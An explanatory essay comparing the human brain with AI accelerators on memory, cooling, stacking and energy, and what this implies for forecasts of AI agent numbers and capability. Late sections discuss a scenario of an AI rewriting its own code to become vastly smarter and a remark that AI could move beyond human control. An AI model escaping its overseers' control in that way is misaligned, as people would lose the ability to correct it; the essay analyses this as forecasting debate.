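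A rack also has slower memory attached to its CPUs, the general-purpose processors that direct the accelerators. NVIDIA lists 54 terabytes of this memory and 20.7 terabytes on the accelerators, for a total of about 75. One rack therefore has more memory than the low estimate for the brain, and eight racks match the high estimate.

The accelerator's fast memory already comes in stacks of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reports eight stacks per Rubin accelerator, which works out to 36 gigabytes per stack. If a stack covers 1.2 square centimetres and is 0.775 mm tall, it stores nearly as much data per litre as the brain does on the high estimate.

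| System | Memory | Memory per litre |
|---|---|---|
| Brain's synapses | 59–590 TB | 44–440 TB |
| One memory stack | 36 GB | about 390 TB |
| Rubin package | 288 GB | 9 TB |
| Rubin rack, all fast memory | 75 TB | 0.05 TB |

Slower storage is even denser. A one-terabyte memory card the size of a fingernail stores about 6,000 terabytes per litre, well above the brain's density. But the flash memory in these cards takes far longer to read and wears out after thousands of rewrites, so AI developers use it to store models rather than run them.

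Olin-Ammentorp's figure covers the strength of each synapse but not which neurons it connects. Naming one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a computer that stored a full address for every synapse would need roughly nine times as much memory. Most connections are local, which would allow shorter addresses. The estimate of 4.7 bits per synapse is also uncertain because it comes from a small sample of synapses in the rat hippocampus, a region involved in memory.

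AI hardware can do far more arithmetic per byte of memory than the brain can. If a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site can do the arithmetic of 1.4 million brains, but its fast memory, up to 42,000 terabytes, would hold the synapses of only about 70 to 700. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell made the same point about the GPUs of 2021. He estimated that one GPU could do a brain's arithmetic but had less than a thousandth of its memory. A thousand GPUs could hold a brain-sized model and run a thousand copies of it at once, though each copy would use far more energy than a brain because of the data it had to move.

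Memory speed also matters. In June 2026, NVIDIA's preliminary data sheet listed Rubin's memory speed as 22 terabytes per second, but its October product page lists 19.2. At the newer figure, reading the whole memory takes 15 milliseconds. Each synapse in the brain receives 0.7 spikes per second, which across all synapses amounts to reading between 41 and 410 terabytes per second without moving the data. A Rubin rack reads 1,400 terabytes per second from its accelerators' memory, so it is faster than the brain in total but much slower per litre.

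### Why fast logic stays flat

The amount of heat a solid object produces grows with its volume, but heat can leave only through its surface. For a ball that produces heat evenly,

**heat flux at the surface = power density × radius ÷ 3**

If a one-litre ball of silicon, 6.2 centimetres in radius, produced as much heat per unit volume as Rubin's dies, about 3,600 watts would have to leave through each square centimetre of its surface, some 27 times Rubin's heat flux. The formula for the temperature inside a ball gives a centre almost 10,000 °C hotter than the surface, far above the melting point of silicon. The ball could be at most 7 millimetres across if the difference had to stay below 30 °C.

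Chipmakers avoid this problem by spreading fast logic over a thin layer with a cold plate on top. A wafer-scale chip is much wider than an ordinary one but no thicker. Doubling the area of a flat chip doubles both the heat and the surface that removes it, so the heat flux stays the same.

The brain can fill all three dimensions because it runs slowly. Cannell estimates that a brain-like machine using 10 watts at a thousand cycles per second would use 10 kilowatts at a million and 10 megawatts at a billion. In a volume of 1.35 litres, 10 megawatts is about 7 megawatts per litre, four times the power density of Rubin's dies. He keeps the energy per operation constant, which tends to understate the power needed at higher speeds because faster circuits usually need a higher voltage.

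The brain also has coolant throughout its volume, which engineers could in principle copy. A one-litre cube that was half Rubin-like silicon and half straight water channels, each a tenth of a millimetre wide, would produce about 870 kilowatts of heat. To remove that heat while warming by 10 °C, water would have to flow through the cube at 21 litres per second, or about 4 metres per second in each channel. That would take a pressure of around 7 atmospheres, which ordinary pumps can supply.

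The cube's electricity would be harder to deliver. At 0.8 volts, it would need more than a million amps, and the conductors would take up space needed for the water. The wires between neighbouring layers would also have to avoid blocking the water channels. In the brain, the same capillaries deliver fuel and remove heat.

### What stacking has achieved so far

Engineers want to stack chips mainly because a chip has room for many more connections on its face than along its edges. With one contact every 10 micrometres, a die at the reticle limit of 26 by 33 millimetres would fit about 12,000 contacts around its perimeter and 8.6 million across its face. Reducing the spacing tenfold would fit ten times as many along the edges and a hundred times as many on the face.

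Stacking has gone furthest in memory. Rubin's stacks have 12 layers of memory chips, and in January 2026 the Korean manufacturer SK hynix showed a 16-layer version with 48 gigabytes. Fitting a third more memory into nearly the same space would raise a stack's density to about 500 terabytes per litre, slightly above the high estimate for the brain.

Some accelerators now stack logic as well, but only one layer runs hot. In AMD's MI355X, from 2025, that layer is the eight processor dies, which sit next to the cold plate, on top of two larger dies that hold cache and connections.

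Memory on top of a processor would be faster, but it would obstruct cooling. In December 2025, the Belgian research centre imec presented simulations of a GPU with four 12-layer memory stacks on top. With the same cooling, the GPU reached about 140 °C, twice its temperature with the memory beside it. Cooling both sides, redesigning the stacks and halving the GPU's clock frequency lowered this to about 71 °C. The slower clock made training steps 28% longer, but imec calculated that the package would still do more work for its size than the conventional layout.

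Another approach is to build new layers of transistors directly on a finished chip, which allows much finer connections than joining separate chips. Also in December 2025, researchers from Stanford and other American universities described a chip built this way at SkyWater's commercial factory. The chip, which combined layers of logic and memory, performed about four times as well as a comparable flat chip. Their simulations of taller versions showed gains of up to 12 times. The result matters because the chip came from a factory rather than a university laboratory, but it was a small prototype made with technology far behind that of current GPUs.

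None of these designs stacks several layers of logic running at full speed. A single layer already produces almost as much heat as cooling can remove. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* puts the practical limit at about one watt per square millimetre for a related chip, Rubin CPX. At its raised power rating of 2,300 watts, the main Rubin chip reaches about 1.3 watts per square millimetre, or slightly less after subtracting the memory's share. The practical limit has therefore risen, but a second full-speed layer would double the heat flux.

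In 2022, Cannell predicted that chips would become harder to cool as transistors shrank. He thought engineers could make a chip's features about ten times smaller in each direction, fitting a hundred times as many transistors into the same area, but that energy use per operation would fall by less than a factor of ten. Chipmakers would then have to leave many transistors switched off or adopt what he called "crazy cooling designs". Liquid channels inside a chip already fit that description fairly well.

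### Does cooling set the size of the brain?

Cannell also argued that cooling partly explains the brain's size. He allowed at least one molecule for each of a precise synapse's 100,000 charge carriers, added the thinnest possible wires, and concluded that the brain's radius is at most 100 times larger than necessary, and more likely 10 times. A brain with a tenth of the radius would occupy 1.35 millilitres, almost the same volume as Rubin's two processor dies.

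He used the Stefan–Boltzmann law to show why the brain can't be that small, calculating how hot it would get if it lost heat only by radiation. He assumed 10 watts and a surface of 0.01 square metres, and described the result as hot enough to boil blood. His numbers give 91 °C, just short of boiling, but the surface area is a bigger mistake. A 1.35-litre ball has a surface of about 0.06 square metres, six times his figure. He may have used the area of one face of a one-litre cube, which is 0.01 square metres. The formula also assumes that nothing around the brain radiates heat back, as in deep space.

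| Power | Surface | Surroundings | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 W (Cannell) | 0.01 m² | Empty space | 91 °C |
| 10 W | 0.06 m² | Empty space | −40 °C |
| 20 W | 0.06 m² | Empty space | 4 °C |
| 20 W | 0.06 m² | Room at 20 °C | 66 °C |

With the correct surface area, a brain giving off 10 watts, Cannell's figure, would freeze in empty space. In a warm room it would still overheat if it could lose heat only by radiation, so Cannell was right that a brain needs active cooling. But the need for cooling doesn't show that the brain's size is close to a thermal limit.

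Critics on LessWrong objected to the formula because brains and chips lose heat mainly by contact with something cooler, such as blood or a cold plate, rather than by radiation. They also noted that a smaller brain would have shorter wires and so use less power. The temperature difference ΔT equals the power P times the thermal resistance R. Halving every dimension would halve P if wires used all the energy, and it would double R because the barrier would be half as thick but have a quarter of the area. ΔT would therefore stay the same. The critic who proposed this was not confident that the barrier would get thinner in practice.

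Cannell replied that he had used the radiation formula only to illustrate how hot a computer would get without active cooling, and that the heat flux through the surface was what mattered. He also argued that shrinking a computer makes it harder to cool. Shorter wires use less energy, but the synapses would use as much as before. If wires and synapses each use half the power, a tenfold reduction in radius cuts the total power only to 55% while the surface shrinks to 1%, so the heat flux rises 55-fold. He added that coolant can enter only through the surface, so a smaller machine can take in less of it.

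He is right about the synapses, and his argument holds for a solid block of logic, but the brain's temperature depends on blood flow and hardly at all on its outer surface. The four arteries that supply the brain take up very little of that surface, with a combined cross-section of roughly half a square centimetre out of about 590. If a smaller brain received the same 0.7 litres of blood per minute and produced no more heat, the blood would still warm by only about a third of a degree.

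A human brain shrunk to a tenth of its radius couldn't work, because its blood wouldn't fit. The brain's vessels hold around 50 millilitres of blood, while the whole shrunken brain would have a volume of only 1.35 millilitres. Capillaries also can't get much narrower, because red blood cells already have to squeeze through them.

Compressing a human brain to a third of its volume seems thermally safe, because its power density would be about the same as that of a rat's brain, which doesn't overheat. The size of its cells, the minimum width of its axons and the space its blood vessels need would probably limit compression before heat did.

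Cannell conceded that the brain is nowhere near the limits of cooling technology, but argued that pumping coolant uses energy and the brain has only about 20 watts. However, pumping blood to the brain takes roughly one watt, since a resting heart uses around 7 watts and the brain receives about 15% of its output. The heart would have to pump that blood anyway to deliver oxygen.

Cannell later wrote that the part about temperature and size was not one of his core claims. The critics questioned whether it would matter for AI even if it were true, since a machine's builders can choose stronger pumps and colder coolant. Liquid nitrogen, for example, could remove much more heat from the same volume than blood does. Colder coolant wouldn't reduce the total energy needed, however. At a tenth of room temperature the Landauer limit is ten times lower, but even an ideal refrigerator needs nine joules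 of work to move each joule of heat back up to room temperature. For every joule a room-temperature machine would have used, the cold one needs 0.1 joules for computing and 0.9 for cooling.

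## What the comparison implies for forecasts of AI

Brains and AI racks do similar amounts of computation per litre. Brains may do far more per joule, but a large AI site does thousands or millions of times more in total than one brain. Forecasters draw conflicting conclusions from these comparisons. Some expect machines to pass human intelligence through sheer size, and some treat energy as a minor expense. Others think the brain's efficiency makes a sudden jump in AI capability unlikely, or that more power achieves little without better algorithms.

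### A brain the size of a factory

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the speed and size of brains and computers much as Legg later did. The argument from size requires only that owners can keep adding machines, even inefficient ones.

One of Cannell's critics on LessWrong used the same reasoning against him, arguing that even if he was right about the brain's efficiency, a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Cannell replied in 2023 that AI already ran on machines of that size and that much bigger ones were out of reach. He estimated that a one-gigawatt site could power about a million GPUs but would cost over $100 billion, and that NVIDIA made fewer than 100,000 of its best GPUs a year. He also doubted that such a cluster could overpower humanity.

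The supply problem didn't last. By January 2026, the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and New Carlisle passed a gigawatt later that year. Cannell's doubt about what a gigawatt cluster could do is harder to settle, because chip counts don't measure ability.

### How much inefficiency is affordable?

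Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the AI 2027 project, asked Cannell why it would matter if an AI used ten thousand times as much energy per computation as a brilliant physicist, provided it was smarter and thought a thousand times faster. He argued that energy makes up less than a tenth of the cost of computing, so AI companies will buy as much as they need. He and Cannell agreed that a machine a billion times less efficient than a brain would be impractical, but that one a thousand times less efficient would not be a problem.

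Current prices support Kokotajlo on electricity. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel puts the rent for a gigawatt of computing at $10 billion to $13 billion a year. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year of electricity costs about $0.7 billion, or 5 to 7% of the rent.

But a less efficient machine needs more chips as well as more electricity, so the rent is the better measure of the cost of inefficiency. The rent is $10 to $13 a year per watt. A machine that thinks at human speed but is a thousand times less efficient than a 20-watt brain draws 20 kilowatts, which costs $200,000 to $260,000 a year. If it were ten thousand times less efficient, it would cost $2 million to $2.6 million a year, which is too expensive for ordinary office work but could be a bargain for research that no person can do. If it were a billion times less efficient, it would cost more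 than $200 billion a year.

### A million agents on one gigawatt

An agent here is one running copy of an AI model that works through a task by itself. The table shows how many agents a gigawatt can run if each draws 1 kilowatt (Cannell's estimate for a brain-sized model on GPUs) or 20 kilowatts. Each agent can work all 168 hours of a week, as many as 4.2 full-time employees work.

| | 1 kW per agent | 20 kW per agent |
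|---|---|---|
| Power compared with a 20-watt brain | 50 times | 1,000 times |
| Agents on one gigawatt | 1 million | 50,000 |
| Full-time employees with the same hours | 4.2 million | 210,000 |
| Rent per agent per year | $10,000–13,000 | $200,000–260,000 |
| Rent per hour of work | $1.10–1.50 | $23–30 |

At Sharma's efficiency of 10¹² FLOP per joule, 1 kilowatt supports 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain. Sharma prefers an estimate of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, so each agent would need 10 kilowatts and a gigawatt would support 100,000 agents. His full range of brain estimates implies between 10,000 and a million agents per gigawatt.

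Counting the work that models do avoids the uncertainty about the brain. Milkweed estimates in *Compute as People* that half an hour on one H100 replaces an hour of expert labour, on tasks that models can already complete. An H100 draws about 1.7 kilowatts, including Epoch AI's allowances for other hardware and cooling, so an agent working at an expert's pace needs about 0.85 kilowatts.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* reaches a similar figure by counting tokens:

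1. In autumn 2025, OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day on hardware equal to some 480,000 H100s.
2. People think at about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. That would make OpenAI's output equal to the thinking of 80 million people.
3. But GPT-5 needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. By that measure, the output equals the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people.
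4. Combining the two methods gives about 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million.

Dividing the same hardware's FLOP/s by Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain would give only about 100,000 brains. If each H100-equivalent draws 1.7 kilowatts, Epoch AI's central figure implies about 350 watts for an agent running around the clock, with a full range of 8 watts to 6 kilowatts. The figure of 20 kilowatts therefore looks too pessimistic for tasks that today's models can do, though it may be realistic for harder tasks that need long reasoning.

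Li and Bye (2026) made this kind of estimate for the whole world in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They projected shipments of fast memory from 2025 through 2027, the number of accelerators that memory can supply, and the number of agents each accelerator can run. With the best current models, the agents could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, or 8 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

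The number of agents per gigawatt is also rising fast. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips have more and faster memory. NVIDIA claims that its GB300 rack runs up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as the older H200. Actual gains may be smaller. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, notes that in a test on one large model, the GB300 reached only about half the throughput Epoch AI had calculated. It also reports that Epoch AI expects a gain of only about 2.2 times per accelerator from the step to Rubin.

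### How fast could the agents think?

*Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expects that the hardware used to train a model could run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. Cannell argued that GPUs can run many copies of a brain-sized network at human speed but can't run a single copy much faster. They disagree partly because they assume different amounts of thinking in each pass through the network.

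A Rubin accelerator takes 15 milliseconds to read its whole memory. If a model fills the memory of all its accelerators, it can complete at most 67 passes per second, however many accelerators share the work. This is slightly slower than a brain if, as Cannell imagines, a network updates about 100 times per second, as neurons can. A language model produces a token with each pass, so it could produce at most 67 tokens, or about 50 words, per second, which is eight times Epoch AI's figure for the speed of human thought. Smaller models, and models that use only some of their parameters for each token, can run faster.

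Running agents faster also reduces the number that a given amount of power can support. If a gigawatt can run a million agents at human speed, it could run at most 100,000 at ten times that speed, and probably fewer, because faster responses require smaller, less efficient batches.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its computing capacity to run about a million copies of its AI at 50 times human thinking speed. If the company has 10 gigawatts of power, the copies would use 600 megawatts, or 12 watts for each unit of human-speed thought, which is less than a brain uses. The forecast assumes specialised chips and large gains in algorithms. Without them, the company could run far fewer copies.

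### Cost against human labour

Epoch AI compares the $50 to $100 that an engineer is paid for an hour-long software task with $1 to $10 for GPT-5. Even an agent that draws 20 kilowatts would cost $23 to $30 an hour. However, these comparisons assume that the agent succeeds. Tunguz, summarising figures that OpenAI published in September 2026, writes that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. If an agent needs 20 minutes of an engineer's help for each hour it works, that help costs $17 to $33, which is more than the $1 to $10 for GPT-5.

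GPU rents may also rise as agents become more useful. Cannell predicted that human-level AI would sharply raise GPU prices until production caught up with demand. Patel's interview discusses why an H100 is worth more now than three years ago, and Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Yet according to a September 2026 headline from Epoch AI, the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year. Both can be true, because a chip that produces more useful work can earn a higher rent while each piece of work gets cheaper.

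### Does a larger system think better?

A million agents of ordinary ability aren't the same as one agent of extraordinary ability. To build a more capable model, developers usually train a larger one on more data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind measured the benefit in 2022 by training more than 400 language models. They fitted this formula to the models' error in predicting the next token:

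**error = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28**

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. E is the part of the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. If developers divide computation between N and D in the best way, using ten times as much computation cuts the removable error by about 30%, and halving that error takes about 90 times as much.

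A small reduction in error can still make an agent much more likely to finish a long task. An agent that makes a fatal mistake once every 1,000 steps on average completes a 1,000-step task 37% of the time, while one that makes a fatal mistake once every 2,000 steps completes it 61% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) makes this argument and reports that larger models could carry out many more steps in a row, even when small models made almost no mistakes on single steps.

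Under the formula, the error of a network that grows without more data keeps falling, but never below E + B ÷ D^0.28. Cannell concludes from this research that the human brain is already too big for the amount it can learn in a lifetime, so a larger one would gain little. He adds that whales and elephants, which have much more room for a large brain, ended up with numbers of neurons and synapses similar to those of humans.

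Hoffmann's work gives a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses counts as a parameter, a brain would need 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens. A person takes in only about 250 million words by the age of 25, millions of times too few. But each eye sends the brain roughly 10 million bits per second, so both eyes together send about 10¹⁶ bits over 25 years of waking life. That would be enough data if every bit counted as a token. A commenter on LessWrong objected to Cannell's argument on the grounds that nobody knows how to convert experience into tokens or whether the rule applies to brains.

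Cluster owners, by contrast, can add data as well as parameters. Epoch AI points out that millions of AI agents could also learn from their work at the same time and share what they learn, while a brain learns only from its own lifetime of experience and from what other people teach it.

### What power buys without better algorithms

More training doesn't always make up for a poor method. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. Performance rose along an S-shaped curve and then levelled off, at different heights for different methods. If a method has a low plateau, using more electricity to train with it eventually improves performance by almost nothing.

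Running finished models for longer also has diminishing returns. According to Tunguz, a 40-fold rise in OpenAI's spending on computing bought three times as many work-hours. If that relation held throughout the rise, ten times the spending would have bought about twice the hours. The figure is second-hand, and work-hours don't measure the quality of the work, but it is a reason not to assume that a thousand times the power yields a thousand times the output.

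Better algorithms can bring large savings. If Epoch AI's figure of a 13-fold annual fall in price applies to a fixed level of performance, the 40% annual gain in hardware efficiency accounts for only a small part of it. Most of the rest must come from smaller models, better training and better use of each chip, and perhaps from lower profit margins.

The two kinds of progress depend on each other, though. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues examined an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They could attribute less than a 100-fold gain to improvements that work equally well at any scale. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over older designs grows with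 the amount of computation, so it would have been much less useful without large clusters.

### Does an efficient brain rule out a sudden jump?

Cannell wanted to refute a particular scenario, in which an AI slightly smarter than people rewrites its own code, becomes vastly more intelligent within days and then designs far better hardware. His argument runs as follows:

1. An AI that matches a person needs about as much computation as a brain.
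2. If the brain is close to the limit for conventional hardware, chips can match its efficiency only after using up most of their own room for improvement.
3. An AI at human level therefore can't quickly gain another factor of a million from better chips. To grow, it needs more machines and more energy, which take time to build.

If the brain were a million times less efficient than practical hardware could be, chips might have two decades of progress left after matching it, and an AI might make that progress much faster.

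The second step assumes that AI will have to be about as efficient as a brain. A gigawatt cluster doesn't need that efficiency, so AI could reach human ability while its chips can still improve a lot. Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips can become about 200 times as efficient as an H100. That is far less than a million times, but it would still be a large gain for an AI already at human level.

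Software is a bigger gap in the argument. An AI that rewrote its own code on an existing cluster could get at most about 2.5 times as much arithmetic from the chips, because they already run at about 40% of their peak in training. Any larger gain would have to come from needing less arithmetic. Cannell thinks no dramatically better alternative to neural networks exists. But a large model learns language from tens of thousands of times more words than a person does. Evolution and the other senses may explain part of the difference, but it still suggests that better learning methods are possible.

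Kokotajlo compared SpaceX with an equally large group of high-school pupils. The two groups' brains use the same amount of energy, but only SpaceX can build rockets. Cannell answered that the difference is knowledge and training. That answer weakens his argument when applied to AI, since a company can copy one well-trained model onto all its machines.

A large population of AI researchers wouldn't necessarily produce a sudden jump either. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes the view, common in San Francisco, that millions of digital researchers would improve their successors in a fast loop. But some steps have to be done in order. If those steps make up a tenth of a project's work, even a million researchers can finish it at most ten times as fast as one, unless they also think faster.

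### The brain as an anchor

The best-known forecast based on the brain is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. She asked when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She took Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and considered several ways to estimate how much training a comparable machine would need. The simplest counts the computation in one human life:

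**10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years) = 10²⁴ FLOP**

At the other extreme, she estimated the computation done by all animal brains during evolution at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which applied neural network scaling trends to a model roughly the size of a brain. She combined the estimates with forecasts of chip prices, algorithmic progress and spending to get a median date of about 2050. In 2022 she revised that date to about 2040.

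Grok 4's training took about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 350 human lifetimes by this measure, and the model didn't transform the world. This is evidence that one lifetime's computation isn't enough to build transformative AI with current methods, as Cotra expected when she gave that estimate little weight. It provides little evidence about the higher estimates. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the method was unsound, because there is no reason to expect a machine that works differently from a brain to need a similar amount of computation.

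Newer forecasts rely more on what AI systems have done. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of software tasks by how long skilled people take, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In 2025 it found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and growth has become faster since then. Forecasters extrapolate the trend and then ask how well such tasks represent a whole job. This avoids guessing the brain's FLOP/s but introduces new uncertainty, because software tasks with clear answers are unusually easy to test and to train for.

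Forecasters still use brain-equivalents mainly to estimate how many AI workers a given amount of hardware can run. Even these estimates depend on the method, and Epoch AI's token-based figure differs from the brain-based one by a factor of 70.

### Electricity in forecasts to 2030

Forecasts of computing usually begin with past growth and then check whether the supply of power, chips and money can support it. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that the capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year, power must grow by

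**3.3 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 2.4 times per year**

The Decoder reports that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts in January 2026. Four more years of growth at this rate would bring them to about 310 gigawatts. But Sharma cites an International Energy Agency forecast that all the world's data centres will use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts. Unless chip efficiency improves much faster, either computing capacity will grow more slowly or data centres will use far more electricity than the agency expects.

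Forecasters disagree about which input will run short first. Li and Bye base their count of agents on memory. In an interview, Patel names ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, as the main constraint by 2030 and expects no serious problem with power in the United States. EPRI forecasts that one of the largest training runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. That much power would be enough for 4 million to 16 million agents at 1 kilowatt each, if the company could get the grid connections or generators.

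### A ceiling and a speed limit

Energy sets a very high limit on AI. Sharma calculates that all the energy humanity uses, about 20 trillion watts, could support 2 billion brain-equivalents at today's efficiency, or between 100 million and 10 billion given the uncertainty about the brain. One commenter on LessWrong found a limit of this size reassuring, since an AI would have to expand the world's energy supply before it could go far beyond humanity's combined brainpower. Kokotajlo replied that AI would be beyond human control long before it had a billion brains' worth of computing.

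Energy has more influence on the pace. A developer who needs ten times the computation must wait for better chips, a larger site or better algorithms, and only better algorithms require no construction. In Sharma's most cautious projection, the largest training run grows 80,000-fold between 2026 and 2035. If efficiency improves 40% a year, the 2035 run would still need about 3,900 times as much energy as the 2026 run. Spread over 100 days, it would draw about 135 gigawatts, more than four times the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025. Unless efficiency improves much faster, growth in training will have to slow well before 2035, whatever the final ceiling on intelligence may be.

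Dependence on large sites also makes AI projects easier to detect. The commenter who found the ceiling reassuring argued that a growing AI would need so much power that energy regulators could notice it. Kokotajlo agreed that nobody can hide a supercomputer from the power company, but thought this would help little because he had never expected a secret basement project to be the first to develop advanced AI.
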